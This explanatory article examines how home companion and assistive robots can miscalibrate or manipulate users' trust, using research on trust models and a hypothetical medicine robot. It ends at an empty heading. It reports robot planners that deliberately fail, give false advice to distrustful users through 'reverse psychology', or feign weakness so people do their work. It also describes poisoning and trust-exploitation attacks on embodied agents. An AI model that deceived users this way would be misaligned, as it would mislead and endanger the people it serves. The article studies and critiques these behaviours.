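# How companion and assistive robots can manipulate users' trust

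## What trust manipulation by a robot means

A companion robot is a physical robot whose main purpose is to provide company or emotional support. An assistive robot is a physical robot that helps a person with daily tasks, care or health routines. Both kinds now work in ordinary homes, often with older people, and the two categories overlap in practice.

ElliQ is a swivelling tabletop companion robot from Intuition Robotics. It chats, suggests activities, gives reminders about medicines and appointments, and can start a conversation unprompted. Older adults in thousands of US homes have one, according to the University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB, 2026), which is recruiting people aged 65 and over to live with an ElliQ for about eight weeks. Hyodol, a soft doll that looks and talks like a seven-year-old grandchild, does a similar job for older people living alone in South Korea.

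ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes Stretch 4, a wheeled assistive robot, in the New Hampshire apartment of Brenda and Brian Marquis. Brian has dementia and a brain injury, and several times a day the robot prompts him to exercise, eat lunch or drink water. A university laboratory runs it; the maker, Hello Robot, does not yet sell Stretch 4 to individuals for home use. According to 林 (2026), in the Taiwanese news article *機器人陪長輩，家人少做什麼？*, the robot gives reminders from a written care routine and can help to read the small print on a medicine bottle, but it has no part in deciding which medicines Brian takes or how much. This is a simple case of boundary-respecting design, which keeps a robot within agreed limits on its role, closeness, movement, data and influence over decisions.

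In a hypothetical case without that limit, an older woman lives alone with a robot that reminds her every morning and evening to take her medicines. For months the reminders are right. At first she checks each one against the pharmacist's list, then she checks only now and then, and eventually she stops. One evening the robot adds that she seemed unsteady today and that perhaps half a tablet would be enough. ElliQ already gives medication reminders and starts conversations unprompted.

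In an online study, *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people a video of a home healthcare robot announcing that it was 4 p.m. and time for the user's medicine, though the user remembered the time as 5 p.m. Asked what they would do in the user's place, 113 chose the robot's time and 53 the remembered one. A warm, chatty robot did not get significantly more compliance than a curt one, and a robot that explained itself did no better than one that didn't. The researchers see a tendency to overtrust, but that conclusion may be premature because the video never shows who was right, a stored schedule is often more reliable than memory, and participants only said what they would do. Still, when the robot gave no explanation, half the viewers attributed the mismatch to the user.

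### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

"She trusts the robot" can mean that she feels confident in it, that it deserves her confidence, or just that she does what it tells her. Automation researchers distinguish these three meanings.

Trust is a user's willingness to be vulnerable to what the robot does, based on what they expect of it. The wording comes from the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that robot researchers still cite for their basic terms, Lee and See called it the most widely accepted definition, though they preferred to call trust an attitude. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance is the resulting behaviour of acting on the robot's advice or leaving a task to it. Trustworthiness, by contrast, is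 a property of the robot, namely how far it deserves trust in a given task.

The distinction matters because people's reliance on a machine does not always match their trust in it. Lee and See mention operators who trust a machine and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on. Conversely, the woman might act on a remark about a dose that she half doubts, because the surgery is closed and there is nobody to ask. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of AI systems that explain their outputs, notes that the trust people report can differ from the trust they demonstrate.

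Trust can also be cognitive, based on judgments of competence and reliability, or affective, based on feelings of warmth, care or closeness. A talking machine can easily produce affective trust. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that software agents can generate confidence, warmth and apparent empathy independently of any demonstrated competence. For example, a robot's kindness about a user's bad night is not evidence that its advice about blood-pressure tablets is reliable.

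Some sociologists doubt that "trust" is the right word. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues, 2025) sets out the objection that a robot can disappoint people but cannot betray them, because betrayal requires self-interest and an intention to harm. On this strict view, people only rely on robots, as they rely on tools. The paper quotes the philosopher Lars Hertzberg, for whom we remain the judge of a person's actions when we rely on them, but let them judge ours when we trust them. Reliance here is a stance, whereas Lee and See use the word for a behaviour. Wacquez and colleagues settle for a looser idea of trust, as a way of engaging with things without stopping to reflect. But Hertzberg's distinction fits the medicine case well, because the woman starts out judging the robot and ends up letting it judge her tablets.

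### Too much trust and too little

A user's trust is calibrated when it matches the robot's trustworthiness in the task at hand. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the robot's trustworthiness, and undertrust is trust that falls short of it, so the user refuses useful help. Lee and See, who call undertrust "distrust", plot trust against capability, with a diagonal line where the two match. People misuse the machine when their trust is above the line and leave a good machine unused when it is below. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a system that tracks calibration while people work with an AI. The system subtracts estimated trustworthiness from estimated trust and gives a warning when the gap passes a threshold, which should be lower for riskier uses.

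The words "in the task at hand" matter because a robot can have a close to perfect clock and calendar but no sound basis for dosing advice. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for the degree to which a person's trust attaches to particular functions rather than to the whole machine. The woman's trust in the reminders is well calibrated, but it becomes overtrust when she extends it to dosing advice, even if she trusts the robot no more strongly than before.

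According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers on automation count trust as calibrated when the system's trustworthiness *causes* it, so trusting a robot the right amount is not enough. Someone who trusts a robot the right amount because it has a pleasant voice is right only by luck. If the next software update makes the robot's reminders unreliable, that person will trust it as much as before because its voice will be just as pleasant.

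Undertrust can also be harmful. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) points out that people who reject a safe and reliable system lose its benefits and, in medical uses, can come to harm. For example, a person who ignores accurate medication reminders may miss tablets.

Overtrust is closely related to automation bias and complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system despite contrary evidence, or to miss what it fails to report. Complacency is reduced vigilance. In *Overtrusting robots*, Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues distinguish overtrust from complacency because an overtrusting person actively assumes the machine can do more than it can. They add that people normally lower their expectations after a visible error, but an overtrusting user either fails to notice the error or notices it and doesn't adjust, so the overtrust persists.

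### What wears away, and when

"Erosion of trust" is ambiguous in a way that hides the main problem. It usually means that people come to trust something less. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), a robotics paper, uses it in that sense to describe how some methods make a robot deliberately unpredictable to force people to comply, and people trust the robot less as a result.

Trust manipulation usually weakens the user's own checking and judgement first, while the trust they feel stays high or grows. From outside, this can look like a successful product, because the user complies quickly and is content. A satisfaction survey would probably find nothing wrong during the months in which the woman stops reading the pharmacist's list.

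If she later learns that the half tablets were a mistake, her loss of trust is a second harm. She may well stop listening to the reminders too, which were good, going from overtrust to undertrust. Wacquez and colleagues note that bad events affect trust more than good ones. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), an experiment with construction-style tasks, willingness to try the robot again was 90% after one failure and 63% after two.

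Deception by a robot affects trust less consistently than plain failure does. *Trust in deceptive robots*, a short review by Esposito, Rossi and colleagues, cites a driving simulation in which trust fell once people discovered that the robot had deceived them, and a multiplayer game in which a robot referee secretly evened out the wins. In the game, trust rose among players who met the honest version of the robot after the deceptive one, and fell among those who met the honest version first. None of these experiments followed people at home for months, so they provide little evidence of how long a user's trust would take to recover there.

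### Persuasion, manipulation and plain mistakes

Trust manipulation is influence that makes a user trust a robot more or less than it deserves by bypassing or exploiting the user's judgement. Honest persuasion appeals to that judgement. For example, a robot that reports a change of schedule and shows the doctor's letter on its screen is trying to change what the user does, but it also gives the user evidence to check.

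*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the existing definitions of manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Covertness most distinguishes manipulation from persuasion. A person being persuaded generally knows that someone is trying to change her mind, whereas a person who doesn't know cannot consent and may fail to resist. Manipulation doesn't require lying. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* gives the example of selective disclosure, which can change a decision even when every disclosed fact is true. A robot could mention each day a woman felt fine on half a tablet and leave out the other days.

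Manipulation does not always require secrecy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists tactics that could reasonably be called manipulative, and several of them are open, such as continual nagging. The list also includes making a person doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on the manipulator's advice. A medicine robot that kept exaggerating how often its user forgets things would be doing a mild version of this.

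Overtrust can also arise without manipulation. If the woman infers from months of good reminders that the robot must know about drugs, she has made an ordinary mistake, and nothing bypassed her judgement. It is harder to classify a case where a maker gives its robot a doctor's manner, sees in trials that people infer medical knowledge from it, and ships the robot anyway. Aroyo and colleagues argue that designers must allow for people's tendency to attribute intentions and competence to machines, and that robot deception can result from negligence as well as intention. By that standard, the overtrust stops being an accident roughly when the maker should have foreseen it.

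Theorists disagree about whether manipulation requires intent, even when the manipulator is human. Carroll and colleagues cite one account that defines manipulation as intentional and another that requires only that the manipulator pursue an aim and be reckless about the means. For machines, they propose a working notion in which a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They add that such intent does not absolve the system's designers. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) would instead attribute intent based on the designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's intention or the foreseeable effects.

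If the aim is to prevent harm, it seems a mistake to define trust manipulation as requiring intent. If a robot leads a user to take half a dose of medicine, the harm is the same whether or not anyone intended it, and the user cannot check anyone's motives. Intent matters more for deciding whom to blame and what to fix.

### Where the influence comes from

Manipulation can be an unintended side effect of design or training. Carroll and colleagues describe two ways an AI system might learn it. Models train on human text, which contains plenty of manipulation, and designers often optimise systems for approval, clicks or time spent, which manipulation can raise. The problem is worse when a system optimises over many steps, because it can shift a person gradually. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which covers language models, also holds that manipulation can emerge from design choices and reinforcement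 learning without intent. By the same logic, a home robot tuned to get its suggestions accepted could learn whatever phrasing achieves that.

These arguments concern chatbots and recommender systems, and how well they apply to robots in the home is an open question. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) gives a reason to expect a stronger effect from social robots, which can combine automation bias with the trust and obligations that people extend to a social peer. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results. Robots were more persuasive than computers in some studies, and patients in healthcare settings trusted and followed robots more than tablets. Other work it cites found no significant difference in trust ratings between a robot and an on-screen version of it, or between a robot and a smart speaker.

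A maker or deployer can also choose to manipulate users. A company that depends on subscriptions has a reason to make its robot hard to give up, and a care provider may want residents to comply. It can be hard to tell from outside whether manipulation is intended or a side effect. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined software companion apps, not robots, that keep users talking after they meant to leave. It leaves open whether this behaviour comes from model optimisation, developers' prompts or fine-tuning.

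An outsider can also take over the robot and exploit the trust it has built up through months of correct reminders. This is a cyber-physical risk, meaning that a fault or attack in software can lead to harm in the physical world. Wang and colleagues suggest that the robot could be hacked, or that an authorised user could maliciously change its information, for example in a case of domestic abuse. An authorised user is not strictly an outsider but exploits trust in the robot in the same way. The viewers in their study rarely thought of an attack. Of the 176 viewers, 35 believed that somebody had altered the robot's information, mostly a relative or a child by accident, and only one gave weak password security as the most likely cause.

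### "Trust manipulation" in the embodied-AI literature

Safety research on robots has recently begun to use the term. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 500 papers on attacks and defences for AI systems that act in the physical world. Under human-agent interaction, it lists trust manipulation alongside the safe handover of objects, and describes trust manipulation as adversarial exploitation of the trust between human and agent. This is narrower than the definition above because it requires an adversary. However, the survey's discussion starts with ordinary miscalibration, in which overtrust leads operators to accept unsafe suggestions without scrutiny and undertrust leads them to leave capable systems unused when time is short.

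Li and colleagues then distinguish two directions of attack. In "trust exploitation", a corrupted agent uses its conversational rapport with a human to deliver manipulative responses. In "interface poisoning", a hostile user plants lasting harmful tendencies in an agent through ordinary language, and these spread beyond that agent. In a home, a visitor or relative with a few minutes alone with a robot might poison it, and the robot would then manipulate the person who lives with it.

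This part of the survey is only one paragraph long, though, and offers little evidence about robots in homes. Two of the works it cites deal with perceived safety, and one of them shows that a robot can meet every engineering criterion and still make people anxious if its movements look unpredictable. That finding does not show whether a robot can lead people to trust it wrongly. The two directions of attack come from PsySafe, a study without robots in which researchers wrote dark personality traits into the prompts of text agents and watched harmful behaviour spread through the agents' conversations with one another. Li and colleagues list the lack of systematic tools for assessing safety weaknesses in human-robot interaction among the field's open problems, and they call for protocols to study conversational manipulation and social pressure without exposing real participants to harm.

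## How trust grows with experience, and how a robot can learn to steer it

The woman with the medicine robot stopped reading the pharmacist's list after months of correct reminders. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) gives a formula for estimating a person's trust from that kind of history. The formula is simple enough to work out by hand, and engineers have since built it into programs that choose a robot's next action. Some of those programs mislead the user, although nobody designed them to.

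### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang keep two running totals for each user, *a* for good experiences with the robot and *b* for bad ones. Expected trust is *a*/(*a* + *b*), which lies between 0 (no trust) and 1 (complete trust). Each success adds a fixed weight to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed weight to *b*. For most people, failures have the larger weight. This is called the Beta model because *a* and *b* also set the shape of a Beta distribution, a probability curve over the range from 0 to 1 whose average is the expected trust.

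Suppose the woman starts with *a* = *b* = 2, a correct reminder counts 1 and a wrong one counts 3. (The weights are only for illustration.)

| What has happened so far | *a* | *b* | Expected trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 30 correct reminders | 32 | 2 | 32/34, about 0.94 |
| Then one wrong reminder | 32 | 5 | 32/37, about 0.86 |
| Then 48 more correct reminders | 80 | 5 | 80/85, about 0.94 |

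So after one wrong reminder, the robot needs 48 correct ones to regain the lost trust, which takes more than three weeks at two reminders a day.

The timing of a mistake also matters. If the very first reminder is wrong, trust drops from 0.5 to 2/7, or about 0.29. After 300 correct reminders, the same mistake only lowers it from 0.993 to 0.984. A long good record should count for a lot, but only while the robot stays the same, and Guo and Yang list constant ability among their model's assumptions. If a software update broke the reminder schedule after five months, the woman's trust would hardly fall after the first mistake.

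Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people, with an average age of 24, who steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' warnings about threats. The drones' reliability was 70%, 80% or 90%, and participants reported their trust after each of 100 trials. Given the first ten reports and every tenth one after that, the model predicted the rest with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two older models, which Guo and Yang had simplified to use the same data, had errors of 0.101 and 0.139. The model fit poorly for a few people whose trust swung up and down throughout, and for others who reported hardly any trust whatever the drones did. The experiment took about an hour, so it can't show whether the model holds over months at home.

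In the model, a user's trust settles at a fixed value with repeated use. If a robot is right 90% of the time, and successes have a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 3, that value is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. Someone who sees every outcome and gives failures more weight than successes therefore ends up a little too cautious, if anything. Lasting overtrust in this model must come from something other than experience alone.

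One way is through failures that the user never sees. Guo and Yang assume that people learn right after each task whether the robot succeeded. In their household example, a robot reminds an older person of a check-up after the doctor has moved the appointment, and the person finds out by turning up on the wrong day. But if the robot wrongly suggests half a tablet, the woman's blood pressure could rise slowly for weeks, and she would have no reason that evening to add 3 to *b*.

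Overtrust can also arise because the totals don't record which task the robot was doing. The woman's 0.94 comes entirely from reminders. If she kept separate totals for dosing advice, they would still be 2 and 2, or 0.5, because the robot has never given any. When she uses 0.94 for the dosing question, she trusts the robot 0.44 more than it has earned, even though every reminder was right. Lee and See's idea of functional specificity describes how far people keep such totals separate.

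Masala and Giorgi (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services*, review a study in which a robot advised older adults about supplements and then about medicines. When the robot had only described the supplements, people trusted it less on medicines. When it had recommended supplements, they continued to trust its recommendations of medicines for more severe conditions. Masala and Giorgi suggest that recommending makes a robot look more expert. They give no sample sizes, so it is hard to know how reliable this contrast is. Still, if a robot switches from describing products to recommending them, people may trust it more on the next task even though it has shown no more skill.

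### What experiments show about trust after errors

Trust can also grow on tasks where a robot can't succeed or fail. In *Understanding The Development of Human Trust in Social Robots*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Ning (2025) had people talk with a social robot called Navel over three rounds of a fortune-telling card game. Cognitive trust stayed level across the rounds, while affective trust rose gradually. Both kinds of trust were higher for a sociable version of the robot than for a plainer one. Only affective trust rose over the rounds, probably because a card reading is neither right nor wrong, so people learned little about the robot's competence but could still come to feel closer to it. The study covered only three rounds of a game, so it doesn't show whether people would become emotionally attached to a robot at home.

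In *Trust Interplay*, Manor, Parush and Erel varied a robot's competence while keeping its manner the same. Thirty students solved visual puzzles next to a robot resembling a desk lamp, which pressed a button to show its own answer. Seven of the ten students with the accurate robot said they would trust its solution to a difficult task, compared with one of the ten with the inaccurate robot. Only one of the thirty students would have trusted the robot to be there for them. In earlier work with the same lamp, attentive gestures raised both kinds of trust, and participants explained that an attentive robot also seemed capable. The findings are tentative because the groups had only ten students each, but they suggest that warmth can make a robot seem more competent, while competence does little to make it seem warm.

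Findings about the effect of robot errors seem to conflict. In *Expectations Vs. Reality*, Aroyo, Pasquali and colleagues (2021) made the humanoid robot iCub break down during a treasure hunt. Players had 20 minutes alone with it to find five hidden eggs and win €7.50, and they could touch its torso to get a hint. iCub wished them luck in a distorted voice, jerked to a halt while pointing, garbled a spoken hint, and finally collapsed with a loud electrical noise and restarted. The team recruited 68 people, left out five because the robot hadn't performed all the faults, and compared the other 63 with 61 people who had played with a reliable iCub in an earlier study.

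Among the players who ran out of time, ratings of iCub's ability, benevolence and integrity did not differ significantly between the faulty robot and the reliable one. All 15 players who found the five eggs accepted the double-or-nothing bet that iCub then offered them. Half of the players heard iCub explain each fault afterwards, but this did not raise trust.

However, only 22 of the 63 players noticed all four faults, even though an online panel had picked those faults as the most severe. Players also went back to the faulty robot for another hint less often than players in the earlier study had, so they relied on it less even where they didn't report trusting it less. The faults may not be the reason, because the new players were already doing worse at the start, when they had heard nothing worse than a distorted "good luck". They were also older (38 on average, compared with 31), and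 several said the prize was much less than they earned in an hour.

Other experiments found that errors reduce trust. In a study that Masala and Giorgi review, older adults liked a robot that behaved warmly and touched them, but they trusted it significantly less when it made a mistake giving medication, no matter how humanlike it was.

Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, also found a clear drop with the humanoid robot Pepper. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes the procedure. Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with a Pepper that either gestured, nodded and made eye contact or stayed motionless. A hidden operator controlled it from a script. Participants picked a survival item for a desert island, and Pepper argued for a different one. They also ranked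 five paintings, heard Pepper's critique and could change their ranking. Pepper's reasoning was sound in the first two interactions. In the third, it interrupted people, made irrelevant remarks and defended its choices illogically.

Pepper's influence on people's decisions then fell by more than half, and reported trust dropped sharply for both versions. With the expressive version, people's behavior was more closely linked to their loss of trust. Their levels of oxytocin, a hormone usually associated with bonding, rose as their trust fell, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of vigilance. The bad interaction came last for everyone in the main procedure, so tiredness, or irritation with a robot that kept arguing, could explain some of the drop. But Topoglu and colleagues report small but consistent support from checks in which the order varied. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026),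 writing about the same study, add that women, mixed groups, other cultures and other robot designs still need testing.

The results most likely conflict because the robots failed at different things. iCub's body and voice broke down, but every hint it gave was correct, and the garbled one could still be read on a screen behind it. Some players said that faults are normal in robots and that this one had kept working. In the Beta model, these players added nothing to *b*. Pepper failed to give good reasons, which were the only basis people had for changing their minds, and the medication robot failed at medication. Pepper was also rude, and people may judge rudeness differently from a broken speaker.

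Expectations probably matter as well. In *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, a Delft master's thesis by a different Guo (2026), people built block structures with either a human or a robot partner. They trusted the robot less at first, but one mistake reduced trust in the human more than trust in the robot. After an apology, an explanation and a promise, trust in the robot returned to its starting level, and trust in the human almost did. However, the gap in people's willingness to rely on the two partners widened again, so a recovered questionnaire score may overstate how much people would rely on the robot.

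If this reading is right, a medicine robot that stutters but keeps a perfect schedule would rightly lose little trust. The worry is that a fluent robot that gives bad dosing advice would also lose little, as long as the harm doesn't show.

### Planning with trust as a hidden state

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) gave a robot a model of how its actions change the user's trust, and let it use that model to plan what to do. The work described above instead treats trust as a side effect of the robot doing its job.

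The trust-POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard framework for choosing a series of actions when something important is hidden. The designer specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each outcome. An algorithm then computes a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. In the trust-POMDP, the state includes the user's trust on a scale from 1 to 7. The robot can't observe trust directly, so it keeps a probability for each level and updates them based on what the user does and how the task goes.

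The task was to clear three water bottles, a fish can and a wine glass from a table. Each time the robot reached for an object, the person could let it carry on or step in and take the object. The team earned points as follows:

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot drops it | Person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

If a person thinks the robot has probability *p* of managing the glass, letting it try is worth 3*p* − 9(1 − *p*), or 12*p* − 9, points on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.75. Chen and colleagues use an S-shaped curve to convert this value into a probability of letting the robot carry on. That probability is about 5% at *p* = 0.5 and about 86% at *p* = 0.9. In their model a person's trust determines *p*, so a robot that raises trust first is more likely to be allowed to try the glass. Failing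 with a bottle loses no points, and people let the robot try it even when they trust the robot very little.

Chen and colleagues used data from 222 online participants to estimate how trust changes, and their planner used that estimate to choose the order in which the robot moved objects. It moved the bottles first and the glass last, whereas a planner that ignored trust started with the glass because it was worth the most. Among 201 new online participants, the trust-aware planner reduced interventions on the glass by 31% and on the can by 54%. With a real robot and 20 participants, it reduced them by 71% on the glass and eliminated them on the can. Teams scored significantly higher with the trust-aware planner in both experiments. Average trust didn't differ significantly between the two planners, so the benefit came from building trust before the robot reached for the risky objects.

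The robot never failed in these experiments, so people were right to let it handle the glass. But the order of events is uncomfortably similar to the medicine case, where the robot gives months of low-risk reminders before it comments on a dose.

Chen and colleagues then tested the planner on a robot that drops the glass nine times out of ten, so the team does better if the person takes over the glass. They lowered the reward for bottles to 0.3 and gave the robot the option of failing on purpose. Under the computed policy, the robot first reaches for the can to test the person's trust. If the person steps in, trust must already be low, and the robot goes for the glass next. If the person doesn't step in, trust is probably too high, so the robot deliberately drops the bottles until the person trusts it little enough to take over the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy averaged −1.36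 points, compared with −1.65 for a policy that maximised trust.

The robot fakes incompetence with bottles, which gives the user a false belief about bottles and no chance to weigh real evidence. This seems manipulative, even though it also brings the user's trust closer to what the robot deserves with the glass, as calibration would. The planner cannot account for this harm because it represents trust as one number for the whole robot. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that several dimensions might be more accurate. They computed and simulated the deliberate failures but did not test them on people.

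### When misleading the user scores best

In Chen's case, the robot lowers trust so that the user will protect the glass. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) found that a simulated robot lowered trust for a worse reason: it could gain more from a user who distrusted it.

In their scenario a person and a robot search 15 sites in a town. The robot scans each site first and then recommends wearing heavy protective gear or going in without it. The hidden state is the person's trust, which follows the Beta model, with a weight of 10 for each success and 20 for each failure. The robot has two actions, recommending the gear or not. The reward combines injury and lost time. With the weights that Guo and colleagues chose, the penalty at each site comes to:

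| | With gear | Without gear |
|---|---|---|
| Threat present | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

On these figures, the gear is worth wearing when the chance of a threat is above roughly 47%. The reward includes no term for honesty or trust.

The robot's behavior then depends on how it expects a distrustful person to act. Under the "disuse" assumption, people with low trust ignore the robot and decide for themselves. Under the "reverse psychology" assumption, they do the opposite of what it recommends. In both cases, the chance that a person follows the advice equals expected trust.

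Suppose trust has fallen to 0.2, the robot assumes reverse psychology, and its scan shows that a threat is certain. If it honestly recommends the gear, the person puts it on only 20% of the time, and the expected penalty is 0.2 × 61 + 0.8 × 110, or about 100. If it falsely recommends going in without gear, the person puts the gear on 80% of the time, and the expected penalty is about 71, so lying protects the person better. The person then finds the threat, sees that the advice was wrong and trusts the robot even less, which makes the next lie more effective.

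A user who reliably does the opposite of what the robot recommends is about as useful to it as one who reliably obeys. A user in between is less useful because their behaviour is hard to predict. When trust is near 0.50, the optimal policy tends to lower it, because failures change trust faster than successes do. With *a* = *b* = 100, for example, one failure takes trust from 0.50 to 0.45, while one success takes it only to 0.52. Guo and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which the robot actively seeks to lower trust further when it is already low. Under the disuse assumption, the manipulation disappears. A user who ignores the robot falls back on poorer information, so the robot does best when people believe it.

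To correct the policy, Guo and colleagues added a bonus to the robot's reward for each recommendation that matches what is really at the site, since a match raises trust. The bonus starts at about 30 points and shrinks almost to zero by the fifteenth site. With it, the robot gives honest advice in most states, but not at the last site, where the bonus is tiny and no later sites remain where trust would matter.

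Honesty lowers the mission score only slightly when trust starts high. With an accurate robot, a user who actually uses reverse psychology, and a starting trust of 0.67, honesty lowered the average score from −798 to −801 and raised final trust from 0.60 to 0.63. With a starting trust of 0.33, it raised final trust from 0.22 to 0.35 but lowered the score from −768 to −833, a loss of about 8%.

The robot can also be wrong about how the user behaves. Using the original reward, the accurate robot scored −809 when it assumed reverse psychology but the simulated person with low trust ignored the robot, compared with −711 when its assumption was correct. All the people were simulated, and it isn't clear how many real users would consistently do the opposite of what a robot tells them. Someone deciding about tablets seems more likely to ignore a robot she distrusts.

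Robots can also learn this kind of manipulation through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from the rewards its actions bring. In *ToP-ToM*, Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023) used this method with a simulated robot that advised a human teammate in Cheat, a card game where players try to get rid of their cards and can challenge each other's claims. When the reward covered only the team's cards, the robot also learned to use reverse psychology, giving bad advice to a teammate with low trust so that the teammate would make the right move. Yu and colleagues also responded by adding a term for trust to the reward.

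A robot can exploit high trust as well. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019), the user doesn't know what the robot is trying to achieve and works it out from its actions, trusting that those actions aren't meant to influence anyone. In one example, a robot and a person are setting a table. Both want plates on it, and each would prefer the other to carry them. The robot could bring two plates at a time, but it brings one and then stops. The trusting person concludes that carrying is hard for the robot and fetches two more. Compared with the robot doing all the work, the robot's payoff rises from 2.4 to 2.8 and the person's falls from 4 to 2. A more suspicious person, who knows that the robot might be pretending and has good reason to think carrying is easy for it, isn't fooled, and the robot carries everything.

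Losey and Sadigh tried something similar with real people. Ten volunteers helped a virtual robot keep a simulated pendulum upright. In some trials, the robot deliberately unbalanced the pendulum at the start. People then worked harder, the pendulum stayed up for less of the time, and they wrongly concluded that keeping it upright wasn't the robot's goal. Because the researchers had scripted this behaviour, the test shows that such a trick works on people, but not that a robot would discover it while interacting with them. Their motive was decent, since patients in rehabilitation can come to depend on a robot that helps too much, and one that holds back might get them moving.

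### From simulated planners to robots at home

These planners' scores depended on what the person did, which depended on what the person believed about the robot. The robot's actions could change that belief, so an optimiser will move it to wherever the score is highest, even though nobody wrote deception into the objectives. Sometimes this produces the level of trust the robot deserves, as when a capable robot starts with the bottles. In other cases, trust ends up well below or above that level.

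The evidence from real people is much narrower than the theory. Chen and colleagues showed that a planner can get people to intervene less by timing its actions around trust. Losey and Sadigh showed, in a study of ten young adults, that a scripted trick can mislead people about a robot's goal. The deliberate failures and the reverse psychology appeared only in computed results. None of this work involved a companion robot in someone's home or a decision about medicines.

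Applying this to the woman and her half tablet takes some inference. Suppose again that a maker tunes a home robot to get its suggestions accepted. If she has a single level of trust for everything the robot does, a planner with a model of her trust could work out that giving many easy, correct reminders first would make her more likely to accept a doubtful suggestion. This is mathematically possible and needs only ordinary components, but whether any product on sale plans this way is a separate question.

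The corrected reward also won't suit every setting. Guo and colleagues can give the robot a bonus for correct advice because each search reveals whether there was a threat. At home, it may take weeks to find out whether advice about a dose was right. A maker might be tempted to reward something easier to measure, such as how much users say they trust the robot, but that would reward the robot for raising trust by any means available. Chen's simulations show that maximising trust can make a team do worse when the robot is unreliable.

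Language models make this problem more pressing, because developers can train them on users' approval, which Carroll and colleagues warn can reward manipulation. Both Delft theses used a language model to generate part of Navel's conversation. Chen's planner loses nine points for a broken glass whatever the person thinks of it, but a model scored only on the user's rating loses nothing for bad advice that the user likes. A robot speaking through such a model could learn to win trust it doesn't deserve, even without an explicit model of trust, though for robots this remains an inference. If the robot also hands over tablets or carries glasses, its user will see some of its errors. That might limit trust in the robot for those tasks, but would do little to limit trust in advice whose effects stay hidden.

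## How small requests lead to larger ones

Every correct reminder gives the woman with the medicine robot a little evidence about the robot. Agreeing to a request can also change how she sees herself, or what she feels she owes the robot, making the next, larger request harder to refuse. Psychologists have studied this effect between people since the 1960s, and a few groups have since looked for it with robots. Most of their participants did what the robot asked, even when the request was odd, but it is much less clear whether the smaller requests beforehand influenced them.

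### Why one yes can bring another

The foot-in-the-door technique involves getting someone to agree to a small request before making a larger one. JoVE's *Persuasion Strategies* (2020) gives the salesperson as a typical user. In the original experiment, published in 1966, Freedman and Fraser asked some householders to answer a few questions, then three days later asked to send a team into their homes. About half of those who had answered the questions agreed, compared with fewer than a quarter of those who got only the large request.

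*Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) summarises three explanations from that study. Doing the small favour may create a sense of obligation, either to the person asking or to oneself. It may get people interested in the topic. Or it may remove an excuse, because someone who has just done such a favour can no longer say that she never does them. The last explanation applies best when the two requests are similar.

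Psychologists usually put the effect down to consistency, meaning that people like to act in line with what they have already done. But a person may say yes twice for other reasons:

- **Reciprocity:** she is returning a favour.
- **Politeness:** refusing feels rude, particularly with a stranger.
- **Authority:** whoever is asking seems entitled to give instructions.
- **Experience:** earlier requests from the same source turned out well, so she trusts the next one.

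People might comply with a robot's requests out of consistency, deference to authority or politeness, and each explanation implies a different pattern. Consistency can only explain compliance after someone has agreed to an earlier request. If people are deferring to authority, an odd request should work as well at the start of an interaction as at the end. Compliance out of politeness should decline as the user and robot get to know each other. A proper test of the foot-in-the-door technique therefore needs a comparison group that gets the large request without the small one.

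Lee and Liang tested the technique with a robot in 2019. *Would You Help Me Voluntarily for the Next Two Years?* (Büttner, Gutzmann and colleagues, 2023) reports that they found a strong effect, regardless of how credible or capable people thought the robot was. This is only one experiment, but if the second finding holds more widely, calibrated trust may not protect users. A person who rightly thinks little of a robot's competence could still be influenced by a series of requests.

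### A treasure hunt in three stages

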